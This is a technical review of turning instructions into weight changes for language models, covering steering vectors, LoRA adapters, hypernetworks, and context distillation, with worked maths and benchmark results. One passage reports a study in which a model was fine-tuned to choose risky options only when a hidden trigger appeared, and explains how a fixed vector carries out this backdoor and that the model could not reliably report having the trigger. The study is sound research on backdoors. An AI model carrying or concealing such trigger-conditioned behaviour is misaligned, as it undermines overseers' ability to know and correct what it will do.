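# Turning Text into Weight Adapters for Language Models: Hypernetworks and Context Distillation

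## Prompts, activation vectors, adapters and hypernetworks

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on the text so far and on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. People usually change a model's behavior by writing an instruction into the prompt. They can also train the weights further, or alter the numbers that pass through the network while it runs. Since about 2021, researchers have worked on another option, in which a second network, called a hypernetwork, takes in an instruction or a document and outputs a small change to the model's weights. If the method works, the changed model behaves as if the text were in its prompt.

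A user might want every answer to start with one sentence that answers the question, followed by the steps as a numbered list. The user types this at the start of a conversation and the model complies, but in a new conversation the next day it writes loose paragraphs again. The first conversation did not change the model's weights, and the instruction existed only in a prompt that the software no longer supplies. To make the instruction last, someone has to keep it in the prompt, the activations or the weights of the base model, whose original weights stay frozen throughout.

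### In the prompt

The simplest remedy is to store the sentence and paste it in front of every conversation. The instruction is about twenty tokens long, so it takes almost no storage. However, it adds computation to each call because of the way a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, handles earlier text.

A transformer represents each token as a vector. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with openly available weights in which that vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. In each layer, an attention block multiplies the vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The block compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and takes more of the value from tokens whose keys match better. A feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. Both blocks add their results to the vector,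 and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An instruction in the prompt affects the answer through attention, because each new token the model produces draws on the keys and values of the instruction's tokens.

Those keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. In Mistral 7B, each token adds a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each in every layer. That is 65,536 numbers per token, or about 1.3 million for the twenty-token instruction. The cache grows with the text unless it has a limit, and Mistral 7B limits its cache to the latest 4,096 tokens.

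For each new conversation, the model therefore has to process a persistent prompt again, or the software has to load a saved cache of it. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) point out in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* that the time and memory for encoding a prompt grow with the square of its length, and that saved caches take up more storage with every additional prompt. This hardly matters for a twenty-token prompt, but it does for a company that puts a long style guide in front of millions of requests.

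### In the activations

Activations are the numbers that the network computes while it runs, as opposed to the weights, which stay the same from one run to the next. An activation vector is a fixed vector that the software adds to the residual stream at a chosen layer. *RealControlBench* (2026) writes the operation as

h̃ = h + λv

where h is the residual-stream vector after that layer, v is the activation vector and λ sets how hard it pushes. The remaining layers then carry on from the shifted vector.

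To obtain v for the formatting example, an engineer would collect answers that follow the format and matched answers that do not, run the model over both sets, average each set's vectors at the chosen layer over the answer tokens, and subtract one average from the other. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) presents this difference of means as the standard recipe. It relies on the observation that many high-level behaviours, such as sentiment or refusal, correspond to roughly linear directions in the residual stream, which may not be true of "one sentence, then a numbered list".

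The engineer has to store only 4,096 numbers for one layer of Mistral 7B, plus the layer's index and λ. But the software has to add the vector on every pass through the network. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a version called Contrastive Activation Addition, which adds the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. When the software stops adding it, the base model returns, though any altered answers remain in the conversation. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of a chat interface do not have.

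### In the weights

Retraining all the weights for the sake of one formatting rule would be absurd, and storing a full copy of the model for each user would be worse. The usual way round this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It leaves each original matrix W alone and adds a removable change, the adapter:

W' = W + αBA

If W turns an input of d_in numbers into an output of d_out numbers, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. Their product BA therefore has the same shape as W. The rank r is far smaller than d_in or d_out.

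For an input vector x, the modified matrix gives Wx + αB(Ax). The product Ax is a list of r numbers, each the dot product of x with one row of A. Multiplying by B then sums the r columns of B, weighted by those numbers. A rank-8 adapter can therefore respond to at most eight independent directions in its input and change the output along at most eight. Its contribution varies with x, whereas an activation vector v is the same for every input.

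The multiplier α is the strength coefficient, and at α = 0 the adapter has no effect. Hu and colleagues write the multiplier as α/r, where α is a constant, so the "alpha" value in a LoRA configuration file is usually only part of the multiplier. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), which generates adapters from documents, uses the simpler form above.

Engineers often put adapters on the query and value matrices only. In Mistral 7B the query matrix has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The value matrix has 4,096 inputs but only 1,024 outputs, because the model's 32 query heads share eight sets of keys and values of 128 numbers each. A rank-8 adapter therefore needs, in each layer,

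- 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers for the query matrix
- 8 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 40,960 numbers for the value matrix

The adapter has 106,496 numbers per layer, or 3,407,872 over 32 layers. The hypernetwork in *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) produces adapters of this shape from task descriptions, and the paper gives the rounded total of 3.4 million. The matrices that the adapter modifies hold 671 million numbers, about two hundred times as many. At two bytes per number, the adapter file is 6.8 megabytes.

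An adapter with 3,407,872 parameters contains as many values as Mistral 7B's KV cache for 52 tokens. It is therefore larger than the cache for a twenty-token instruction, so size alone is no reason to take a short rule out of the prompt. For a 4,000-token style guide, however, the cache would be about 77 times as large as the adapter.

The software can merge the adapter into the model by computing W + αBA once and saving the result in place of W. The instruction then takes up no tokens or cache, and the model needs no extra computation. Subtracting αBA restores the original weights. But a merged model applies the format to everyone who uses it, so a provider with many users has to keep A and B separate, choose the right pair for each request and do the extra multiplication. Hu and colleagues recommend this only where some delay is acceptable, but it lets the provider store the large model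 once. For GPT-3, with a 350-gigabyte base model and 35-megabyte adapters, they calculate that a hundred adapted versions take about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. *Small Is Enough* (2026) uses the same arrangement for personal writing style, with one small adapter per user and a shared frozen model.

Weights are persistent in that the model does not have to process the instruction again, but an adapter has no effect unless it is loaded.

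### Training an adapter and training a generator of adapters

Adapters are usually trained by gradient descent. Training starts with B at zero, so the model is at first unchanged, and adjusts A and B until the model's answers fit examples of the desired behaviour. The examples can come from the model itself, as in context distillation, which trains the model to give the same output without the instruction as it gives with it. Either way, each adapter covers one instruction, so switching from numbers to bullet points means training again.

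A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network or, in this case, an adapter for it. A hypernetwork H with parameters φ maps a text c to a weight change, ΔW = H_φ(c). Phang, Mao and colleagues (2022) describe the training procedure in *HyperTuning*. Each step samples a task from a large collection. The hypernetwork takes a few worked examples of the task as input and outputs parameters for the base model. The base model then uses those parameters to predict the answer to another example of the task, which was not in the hypernetwork's input. The error is backpropagated through the frozen base model into the hypernetwork, and gradient descent updates φ.

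In ordinary training, gradient descent adjusts A and B, whereas here they are intermediate results that the hypernetwork computes anew for each task. Phang and colleagues considered the more obvious approach of first training an adapter for every task and then teaching the hypernetwork to reproduce those adapters. They rejected it because it needs many separate training runs and does not let what the network learns on one task help with another.

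This one-time process over many texts is called meta-training. Afterwards, the hypernetwork can generate an adapter for a new instruction in a forward pass, with no examples of the desired behaviour and no gradient descent. Besides requiring meta-training, this approach gives less assurance that the adapter will work. Ordinary training corrects an adapter by comparing the model's behaviour with the desired behaviour, whereas a hypernetwork only predicts the adapter that such training would have found. The prediction may be poor for an instruction unlike those in meta-training.

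Size is also a problem, because a final layer with 512 inputs and 3,407,872 outputs would need 1.7 billion weights, a quarter as many as Mistral 7B has. Most designs avoid this by reusing one small output network to generate each piece of the adapter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *SHINE* that pieces generated separately may not fit together, and their hypernetwork exchanges information between layers before it outputs any weights.

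*vSFT* (2026) notes that people can also store and edit generated adapters as natural language and turn them into weights only when needed. The user in the example could keep the formatting rule as a sentence, change "numbered list" to "bullet points", and generate a new adapter in one forward pass.

### Early work on generated weights

The idea predates modern language models. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed "fast weights", where one network produces context-dependent weight changes for another. Ha, Dai and Le (2016) coined the term hypernetwork in *HyperNetworks*. One version took a learned vector for each layer and produced the filters of an image-recognition network; another took the running state of a recurrent network and produced weights that changed at every step of a sequence. On handwritten digits, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters expanded a vector of four numbers into 12,544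 weights, and the resulting classifier reached 99.24% accuracy, against 99.28% for the conventional one. Ye and Ren (2021) used task descriptions as input instead. Their *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* turned a description into small bottleneck networks, a forerunner of LoRA, which were inserted into the language model BART. BART still received the description as input, so the method improved the use of a prompt without replacing it. In *Hyperdecoders*, Ivison and Peters (2022) generated a separate set of inserted modules from the encoded form of each input. The modules can therefore adapt to each question, but there is no single set to save and reuse for a standing instruction.

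HyperTuning came closer to that need by turning up to sixteen worked examples, or a task definition, into either LoRA adapters or prefixes (artificial keys and values that precede the real ones) for a frozen T5 model, which could reuse them on every later input. On eight held-out tasks, the LoRA version averaged 53.3, against 55.4 for a fully fine-tuned T5 that had the examples in its input. *HINT* (Ivison, Bhagia and colleagues, 2022) converted an instruction, with or without examples, into bottleneck modules and prefixes. It also passed an encoded copy of the instruction to the decoder, so part of the text's effect still bypassed the weights. Mu and colleagues' model compressed a prompt into the cached keys and values of one or a few "gist tokens", without generating any weights. They reported compression of up to 26 times, equivalent to reducing a prompt of about 26 tokens to one. On instructions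 written by people, ChatGPT as judge preferred the answers of their compressed LLaMA-7B 45.8% of the time, where 50% would be parity with the uncompressed version. *Generative Adapter* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) had largely reached the modern form. Its generator, with about 500 million parameters, used the base model's own hidden states as it processed a text in chunks to produce a low-rank adapter of about 32 million numbers for a frozen Mistral-7B or Llama2-7B. Each new chunk updated the adapter without a second pass over the earlier ones. On questions about news documents, with contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, the adapted model scored 31.5 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, against 19.5 for supervised fine-tuning.

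## Choosing between an activation vector and a weight change

An activation vector or an adapter could encode the formatting rule from the earlier example. Most of their practical differences arise because the vector v is the same for every input, while the adapter's contribution αBAx varies with x.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write both as changes to one formula. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and may add a bias b, a list of numbers that does not depend on the input. After an intervention, the layer computes

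(W + m₁ΔW)x + (b + m₂Δb)

where m₁ and m₂ set the strength. An adapter supplies ΔW and an activation vector supplies Δb. A vector is therefore a kind of weight change itself, though a very restricted one.

### A two-dimensional example

An example with two-number vectors shows the difference, although real internal vectors have thousands of numbers. A rank-1 adapter with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) written as a column, and α = 1 gives a matrix BA with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). For the input x = (1, 0), Ax is 1 and the adapter adds (0, 1). For x = (0, 1), Ax is 0 and the adapter adds nothing. If the first number were high in requests for instructions and the second in requests for an opinion, this adapter would change only the answers to requests for instructions. Adding the vector v = (0, 1) would change the answers to both, and scaling it down would weaken both changes equally. An engineer could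 add a classifier that switches the vector on only for the right requests, but the selection would then depend on the classifier rather than the vector.

An adapter also has limits, because BAx is linear in x. The input (3, 0) gets a push of (0, 3), and the input (−1, 0) gets a push of (0, −1), in the opposite direction. The adapter needs the nonlinear steps in the rest of the network to switch on only above a threshold.

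Now suppose that every input has the form (1, t), where only t varies. Ax is then always 1, and the adapter adds (0, 1) every time, exactly as the vector does. An adapter reduces to a fixed vector whenever BAx is the same for all the inputs that the model meets. Usually this holds only roughly. If x̄ is the average input, then

αBAx = αBAx̄ + αBA(x − x̄)

The term αBAx̄ is the fixed vector closest to the adapter's output in squared error. Replacing the adapter with this vector loses the remaining term.

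### Adapters that behave like vectors

Sometimes the loss is small. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on data that implied something without stating it. In one task, they trained the model to always choose the risky option (or always the safe one) in invented scenarios, then tested whether it would describe itself as risk-seeking or cautious. In other tasks, the training data referred to a city or a Python function only by a code name, and the model had to identify the city from its distances to other cities or describe the function from its inputs and outputs.

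Wang and colleagues trained a rank-64 adapter at a single layer and recorded the vectors it added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. A rank-64 adapter can add vectors in 64 independent directions, but nearly all pairs of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so they lay roughly along one line. This measure ignores length and sign, so the adapter could still vary both. However, a fixed vector trained from scratch did as well as the adapters or better on the tests for these tasks. For the cities and functions, the software added the vector only at the code name's tokens, so the condition for applying it did not have to be learned.

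They also trained the model to choose the risky option only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A fixed vector, always added at the last token before the answer, achieved almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind, even though the task seems to call for an adapter. They suggest that the vector changes the last token's query so that it matches the keys of the trigger's tokens. Attention then brings in information that favours the risky option, but only when the trigger is present. In support of this, the trigger stopped working when they restored the base model's queries at that token. So adding the same vector at one layer can have different effects on the answer, provided that later layers can distinguish the cases. Neither the vector nor the adapter got the model to report reliably that it had a trigger, which was the harder test in that task.

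The distinction between editing activations and editing weights is also less sharp than the names suggest. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses "steering" for small trained functions that change the residual stream by an amount that depends on its current value. With only 0.04% of the model's parameters to train, these functions came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, and they outperformed LoRA. The result is little evidence about fixed vectors, but it suggests that whether an edit depends on the input matters more than whether it is made to the weights or the activations.

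Adila and colleagues found that a change to the feed-forward weights alters only what that network adds to the residual stream, whereas an edit after the block acts on the sum of that output and the part that bypasses the network. When they trained both together and forced them to use different directions, accuracy rose by up to 3.8% over either one alone. Input-dependent edits require more computation during generation. According to *WAQS* (2026), a method that derives its direction from a nonlinear classifier has to recompute it at every generated token, while a fixed vector needs only an addition.

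### A prompt as a rank-one weight change

A prompt affects each token differently, as a conditional adapter should. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that for any one token, a rank-one change to the feed-forward weights can reproduce the prompt's effect exactly.

Let a be the output of the attention block at some token when the instruction is missing, and a + δ the output when it is present. The difference δ is the instruction's contribution at that layer, because attention is the only step at which a token takes in information from other tokens. The feed-forward network, which the paper calls an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then multiplies its input by a first weight matrix W. With the instruction present, the result is

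W(a + δ) = Wa + Wδ

Without the instruction, but with a changed matrix W + ΔW, the result is Wa + ΔWa. The two agree if

ΔWa = Wδ

Many matrices satisfy this. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared numbers. Multiplying this matrix by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels it. The matrix is a single column times a single row, so its rank is one. In the notation of LoRA, B is Wδ and A is aᵀ/‖a‖². An input at right angles to a gets the same result as before. If W leaves its input as it is, a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1), the formula gives exactly the adapter of the two-dimensional example.

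The proof assumes only that the vector a is not zero and that the network after the attention block begins with an ordinary matrix multiplication. Earlier proofs of this kind required a simplified, linear form of attention or a prompt made of worked examples. The derivation above leaves out the skip connection, which also carries the attention output around the feed-forward network. δ would still be missing on that path, so the full theorem adds δ again as a bias at the end of the block. That bias is an activation vector, so in a real transformer the equivalent of a prompt at one token is a rank-one weight change plus an activation vector in each layer.

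Dherin and colleagues checked this in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs of the prompted and patched networks differed by about one millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result from the last token to other positions, again with a rank-one change.

The theorem does not save computation, because finding δ requires running the model with the prompt. It also gives a separate patch for each token.

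### Making one change serve many tokens

How much a token draws on the instruction depends on its query, so δ varies from token to token, and so does a. A small extension of the example shows why this is a problem. Keep W as the matrix that changes nothing, and suppose that the instruction has these effects:

- at a token with a = (1, 0), it adds (0, 1)
- at a token with a = (1, 1), it adds nothing
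- at a token with a = (2, 1), it adds (1, 0)

The patch for (1, 0) would also add (0, 1) at (1, 1), where the instruction adds nothing. The matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, −1) is correct for both tokens, but no matrix can also be correct for the third token, (2, 1). Because (2, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (1, 1), any matrix that is correct for those two must add (0, 1) at (2, 1), where the instruction adds (1, 0).

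A change to a weight matrix with 4,096 input dimensions could produce exactly the desired outputs for up to 4,096 linearly independent inputs. But a few dozen ordinary answers contain more tokens than that, and a rank-8 adapter can only change the outputs along eight directions. An adapter that permanently replaces an instruction therefore has to approximate a very large number of token-specific changes at once. It can do this well if those changes are similar, as they presumably are for an instruction about tone of voice.

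Dherin and colleagues used least squares to fit one fixed matrix to many patches. They did this in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, using between 1 and 100 queries for fitting and 100 others for testing. With few fitted queries, the matrix worked for those queries but poorly for new ones. The gap narrowed as the number of fitted queries grew.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, took this to a real language model, Gemma 3 1B. For each example i they record the difference δᵢ that the instruction makes to the attention output aᵢ. The best fixed vector is the average of the δᵢ, which gives a justification for the difference-of-means recipe. The best fixed matrix is

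ΔW = (Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The first factor sums the token-specific changes, and the second corrects for the overlap between their inputs. The algorithm runs the original model with the instruction and the patched model without it, both on the same text, including the answer. It updates each layer to reduce the difference between the two, without using gradient descent.

With ten examples, the patched model got 100% right without the instruction when adding or multiplying three single-digit numbers, although this is the best result over ten update steps. The original model also got 100% with the instruction. On word translation from French, scored by similarity of meaning, the patched model reached 92.7, against 97.4 for the prompted model. In a rewriting task, it cut the share of toxic sentences from 90.5% to 6.2%, about the same as the prompt, but its rewrites kept less of the original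 meaning. On naming a country's capital, its accuracy was 47.6%, against 79.0% for the prompted model.

The most useful test for storing facts used a made-up dictionary of keys and values. With 32 entries, the patched model answered 91% of lookups correctly when the questions were worded like those used to make the patch, but only 42.7% when they were reworded. Even with four entries, rewording reduced accuracy from 100% to 83.3%. The patches depended partly on the form of the question, which is an expected failure when a matrix is fitted to a narrow sample of inputs.

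### Head-to-head tests

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the standard comparison of prompts, fine-tuning and activation vectors. The goal is to make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. The benchmark uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Each method gets up to 144 training examples per concept, half of them with the concept present. For the prompting baseline, another language model writes a prompt for each concept. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

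Averaged over both models, prompting scored 0.894, LoRA 0.615, and difference of means, the simplest activation vector, 0.239. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, also adds a fixed vector to the activations but finds it by gradient descent, and it scored 0.543. Training the vector therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap between difference of means and LoRA, even though the vector did not depend on the input. Another trained vector in the same comparison scored 0.026, so training does not guarantee success.

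The design of *AxBench* helped the vectors in two ways. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each vector and chose the best on half of the requests, while the adapters had one fixed strength. The task is also to bring in the concept whatever the request, which suits adding the same vector every time. *AxBench* doesn't test conditional rules ("do this only when"), where an adapter should have the clearest advantage.

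Two studies from 2026 support the view that how a vector is found matters a great deal. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a fixed vector at one layer that beat the strongest activation baseline on *AxBench* by 0.28 to 0.32 points, or 48–70%, though prompting still scored higher. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) revisits sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to split activations into many separate directions without labelled data. Vectors from these networks had averaged 0.165 in the original comparison, but they came close to the LoRA score when a supervised procedure was used to choose and label the directions.

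A hypernetwork can also produce vectors. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained one on about 16,000 instructions from *AxBench*. The hypernetwork is a copy of the base model with some later layers removed. A small network turns its final state into a vector, which is added at layer 20 of the base model. One version uses only the instruction, so its vector can be reused for any later request. Another also uses the base model's activations on the user's request and produces a new vector each time. The table gives their scores at layer 20, where "new" marks instructions the hypernetwork wasn't trained on. The other trained methods learn each instruction separately, so they have no scores in the "new" columns.

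| Method | 2B model, known | 2B model, new | 9B model, known | 9B model, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | – | 0.602 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (trained fixed vector) | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| *HyperSteer*, one vector per instruction | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| *HyperSteer*, new vector per request | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

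Letting the vector depend on the request raised the score on new instructions by 63% on the smaller model and 48% on the larger one. That is a large gain for concepts that do not seem to need conditional behaviour, though some of it may come from the extra attention modules in this version. The hypernetwork also has to run again for every request, which removes much of the appeal of a stored vector. The reusable vectors did much worse than a prompt on new instructions. On the 9B model, however, they scored about as well there as the LoRA adapters and ReFT-r1 vectors did on instructions for which those had training data.

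Sun and colleagues also tried training the hypernetwork to reproduce existing vectors, the kind of shortcut that HyperTuning rejected for adapters. In a small test with ten concepts, this approach worked about as well as training on the base model's answers.

The most relevant evidence for the formatting rule comes from Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) in *First-Order Steering*. They trained rank-8 adapters to make three models answer in bullet points, with elaborate analogies or in archaic language. They then derived vectors from the adapters by computing how a layer's output begins to change as the adapter's strength rises from zero, and averaging this over many prompts. Much like αBAx̄ above, the result leaves out whatever varies with the prompt. It also leaves out any nonlinear change in the output at higher strengths.

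A classifier checked answers to new prompts for the behaviours, which were tested both alone and in combination. The adapters produced bullet points 94.3% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the derived vectors and 42.9% for Contrastive Activation Addition, which uses a difference of means. For analogies, the rates were 74.2%, 20.2% and 2.1%, respectively. These rates do not measure the quality of the answers.

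The comparison is also uneven because the adapters worked at every layer and the vectors at only one. When Kunda and colleagues applied their derived vectors at every layer, bullet points appeared in 89.2% of answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, compared with 98.5% for the adapter. The rates were 64.1% against 91.2% on Mistral 7B and 55.9% against 93.2% on Gemma 4 E2B. On these two models, the vectors' rates hardly differed from those with one layer. A fixed vector seems to capture most of a formatting habit in some models and little more than half of it in others, and so far the only way to find out which is to test each model.

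### The case for each

A vector is tiny, simple to scale and, if a difference of means is good enough, quick to make. It can also be easier to inspect. For example, the words closest to a vector that Wang and colleagues extracted from their safety-trained adapter included "cautious" and "lowering". But difference of means scored far below both LoRA and ReFT-r1 in *AxBench*. ReFT-r1 needs gradient descent for each instruction and *HyperSteer* needs a trained hypernetwork, much as adapters do. Xu and colleagues found that both vectors and weight changes make answers less coherent when applied too strongly.

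An adapter has more capacity than an activation vector. It can respond to several input features in each of many matrices while barely affecting inputs that lack those features. This matters when different requests need different changes. A dictionary is an extreme case, because each key needs its own value, and the same vector added for every key carries no information about which value belongs to which key.

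More capacity also makes it easier to overfit the training data. In Wang and colleagues' tasks with code names, adapters at every layer learned the training data but got almost nothing right on the tests of wider understanding. Adapters at a single layer did much better, probably because they overfitted less. Results like this are a reason to doubt that an adapter will generalise further than a vector just because it changes the weights.

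The prompt is still the baseline to beat. It scored highest in *AxBench*, and its lead over LoRA was far larger on the 9B model than on the 2B model, presumably because larger models follow written instructions better. The table below is for cases when the prompt has become too long, too expensive or too easy to lose. Its advice is best supported for tone and least supported for procedures, where the closest test above is adding and multiplying three numbers, which the base model could already do.

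| What the text contains | Where to put it | Reason | What to test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tone, such as "write warmly and plainly" | A trained activation vector; an adapter if the tone is too weak or the answers lose coherence | Nearly every token needs a similar push | Requests where the tone could do damage, such as code or a quotation |
| A conditional rule, such as "use a numbered list only for instructions" | An adapter; a vector only if a classifier switches it on reliably | The change has to be large for some inputs and close to zero for others | Pairs of similar requests, only one of which meets the condition |
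| A body of facts, such as a product manual | The prompt for as long as it fits, then an adapter | Each question needs a different answer | Reworded questions, which cut accuracy by more than half in Mazzawi and colleagues' largest dictionary |
| A procedure, such as the checks before a refund | The prompt, or an adapter if the same procedure recurs very often; a vector at most to trigger a skill the model already has | The right next step depends on the results of earlier steps | Cases that take an unusual branch or stop early |

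## Training an instruction into the weights by context distillation

Context distillation can train an adapter to follow the formatting rule using the answers the base model gives when the rule is in its prompt, so nobody has to write or label examples.

### The procedure and its objective

Papers call the prompted base model the teacher and the model in training the student. The two start with the same weights and differ only in what they read. An engineer goes through these steps:

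1. Fix the text c, here the formatting rule.
2. Collect or generate queries x, such as "Can I freeze cooked rice?"
3. Give the teacher c and x, let it write an answer y, and record the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens at each position in y.
4. Give the student x and the same answer y, but not c, and compute its probabilities at the same positions.
5. Adjust the adapter by gradient descent so that the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's, and repeat with other queries.

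The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the vocabulary, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_v P(v) ln(P(v) / Q(v))

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Training looks for the adapter that minimises

L = E[ (1/|y|) Σ_t KL( p(· | c, x, y_<t) ‖ q(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

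Here p is the teacher's distribution over the next token and q is the student's, which depends on the adapter. The answer y has |y| tokens, t is a position in it, and y_<t is the part before that position. E is the average over the queries and the teacher's answers to them. The text c appears in p but not in q, so the adapter has to reproduce its effect.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and the model is about to write the first word of its answer about the rice. With the rule, the teacher gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8, "Well" 0.1 and "Sure" 0.1. Without it, the untrained student gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The divergence is

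0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 1.109 − 0.161 − 0.110 = 0.838

If training moves the student to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the divergence drops to 0.092.

An engineer could also train the student to predict only the word that the teacher happened to choose. This is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, and it discards the information that "Well" and "Sure" were equally likely alternatives. Charakorn and colleagues trained their hypernetwork for documents both ways. It scored 0.819 on a reading test when trained to match the probabilities and 0.763 when trained to predict the chosen words. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, so the researchers stored only the 16 most probable ones at each position.

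### Choosing the queries

With a single training query, the student can reach a low loss by memorising one answer. An adapter trained only on the rice question might learn to say that rice freezes well, which would not help it answer a question about bicycles.

Charakorn and colleagues measured this on 100 samples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. They distilled each passage into an adapter and scored its answers relative to those of the unmodified model with the passage in its prompt. Training on the test question itself gave a score of 0.988. Training on other questions about the passage gave 0.506 with 20 questions, 0.601 with 50 and 0.650 with 100. One question was therefore enough to teach its own answer, but even 100 questions left out a good part of the passage. A formatting rule probably needs fewer queries, because every query exercises the same rule, whereas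 training on a question about one fact teaches little about the others.

A language model can write the queries. Mu and colleagues point out that the prompted model can produce both the queries and the answers, so the method needs no outside data. For their training data, Charakorn and colleagues had a larger model write five questions about each text. They then gave it those questions with its answers and asked for five harder ones that did not overlap with the first five. They discarded the larger model's answers and had the base model answer the questions with the text in its prompt.

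Questions about the text work as training queries for a document, but a formatting rule needs queries that never mention formatting, including some where the rule should change nothing. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) shows the problem with too narrow a range of inputs. In one experiment, a model was trained to link four classification tasks to index numbers, so that it could identify the task from the number alone. The numbers were then shuffled and the model was trained again on the new pairing. When each number appeared only with inputs typical of its task, the model reached 68% accuracy with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, so it was mostly recognising the type of input and ignoring the number. When every number appeared with inputs from all four tasks, accuracy was 70% with the right number and 16% with a wrong one.

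An adapter for "use a numbered list only for instructions" can learn the same shortcut. If all the training queries ask for instructions, an adapter that answers every query with a numbered list fits them perfectly.

### From a long assistant prompt to Prompt Baking

The term "context distillation" comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. They started with models that had only learned to continue text, and used a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations to make them behave like an assistant. They introduced context distillation to get this behavior without such a long prompt.

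Context distillation trains the model on what follows from the prompt, which has a different effect from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list makes a model assign a higher probability to such lists, but does not make it start its next text with 64.

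In this early version, the training text came from existing sources rather than from the teacher or the student. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), half of it was ordinary pretraining text and half came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The engineers ran a model with 52 billion parameters on the prompt followed by each passage. At each position, they stored the model's 50 most probable tokens and put the remaining probability into a 51st category.

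Distillation reduced toxic output about as much as the prompt did. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues regard as weak evidence that distillation performs slightly worse.

Snell and colleagues turned the technique into a general training method. Their teacher model received a task description with two good and two bad examples, while the student received only the input. Training raised the student's score for overlap with the reference answers from 9.0 to 34.7, about three quarters of the way to the teacher's 43.4. The student also processed 11 times fewer tokens than the teacher.

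They also compared distillation with fine-tuning directly on the same examples, in a task that turns questions into database queries. With eight examples per database, the distilled student got 27.9% right, the fine-tuned model got 18.9%, and the teacher, with the examples in its prompt, got 28.2%. Eight examples are very little data for gradient descent, but the teacher can use them to generate training data for the student from any number of new inputs.

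*Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) trained LoRA adapters with the forward objective given above. It took its queries for instructions from SQuAD, whatever the instruction was about. The resulting models came within 8% of the prompted model on following instructions and, for prompts with worked examples of reasoning, within 1.4% on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The effect of a prompted persona faded over long conversations, while that of a trained-in persona stayed nearly constant. When Bhargava and colleagues kept fewer than a certain number of the teacher's probabilities, the student did not generalise to new queries.

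Stopping the training early weakened the instruction's effect. With a prompt that told the model always to be sad, negative sentiment in its answers rose smoothly during training from the unprompted level to the prompted one. Midway through training, the answers were all moderately sad, rather than some being neutral and others miserable. Stopping early worked less well for facts, because half-trained models sometimes made up related information.

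Bhargava and colleagues then added the prompt back to the trained model, which often scored higher than the original model with the same prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 1.4 points above Meta's published figure for the model. They also tried updating the teacher during training, so that the target was always the current model with the prompt added. On instruction-following tasks, this raised accuracy by 15–40% over the original prompted model. However, this kind of training exaggerates the effect of the prompt rather than reproducing it, which is useful for accuracy in mathematics but perhaps not for setting a tone of voice.

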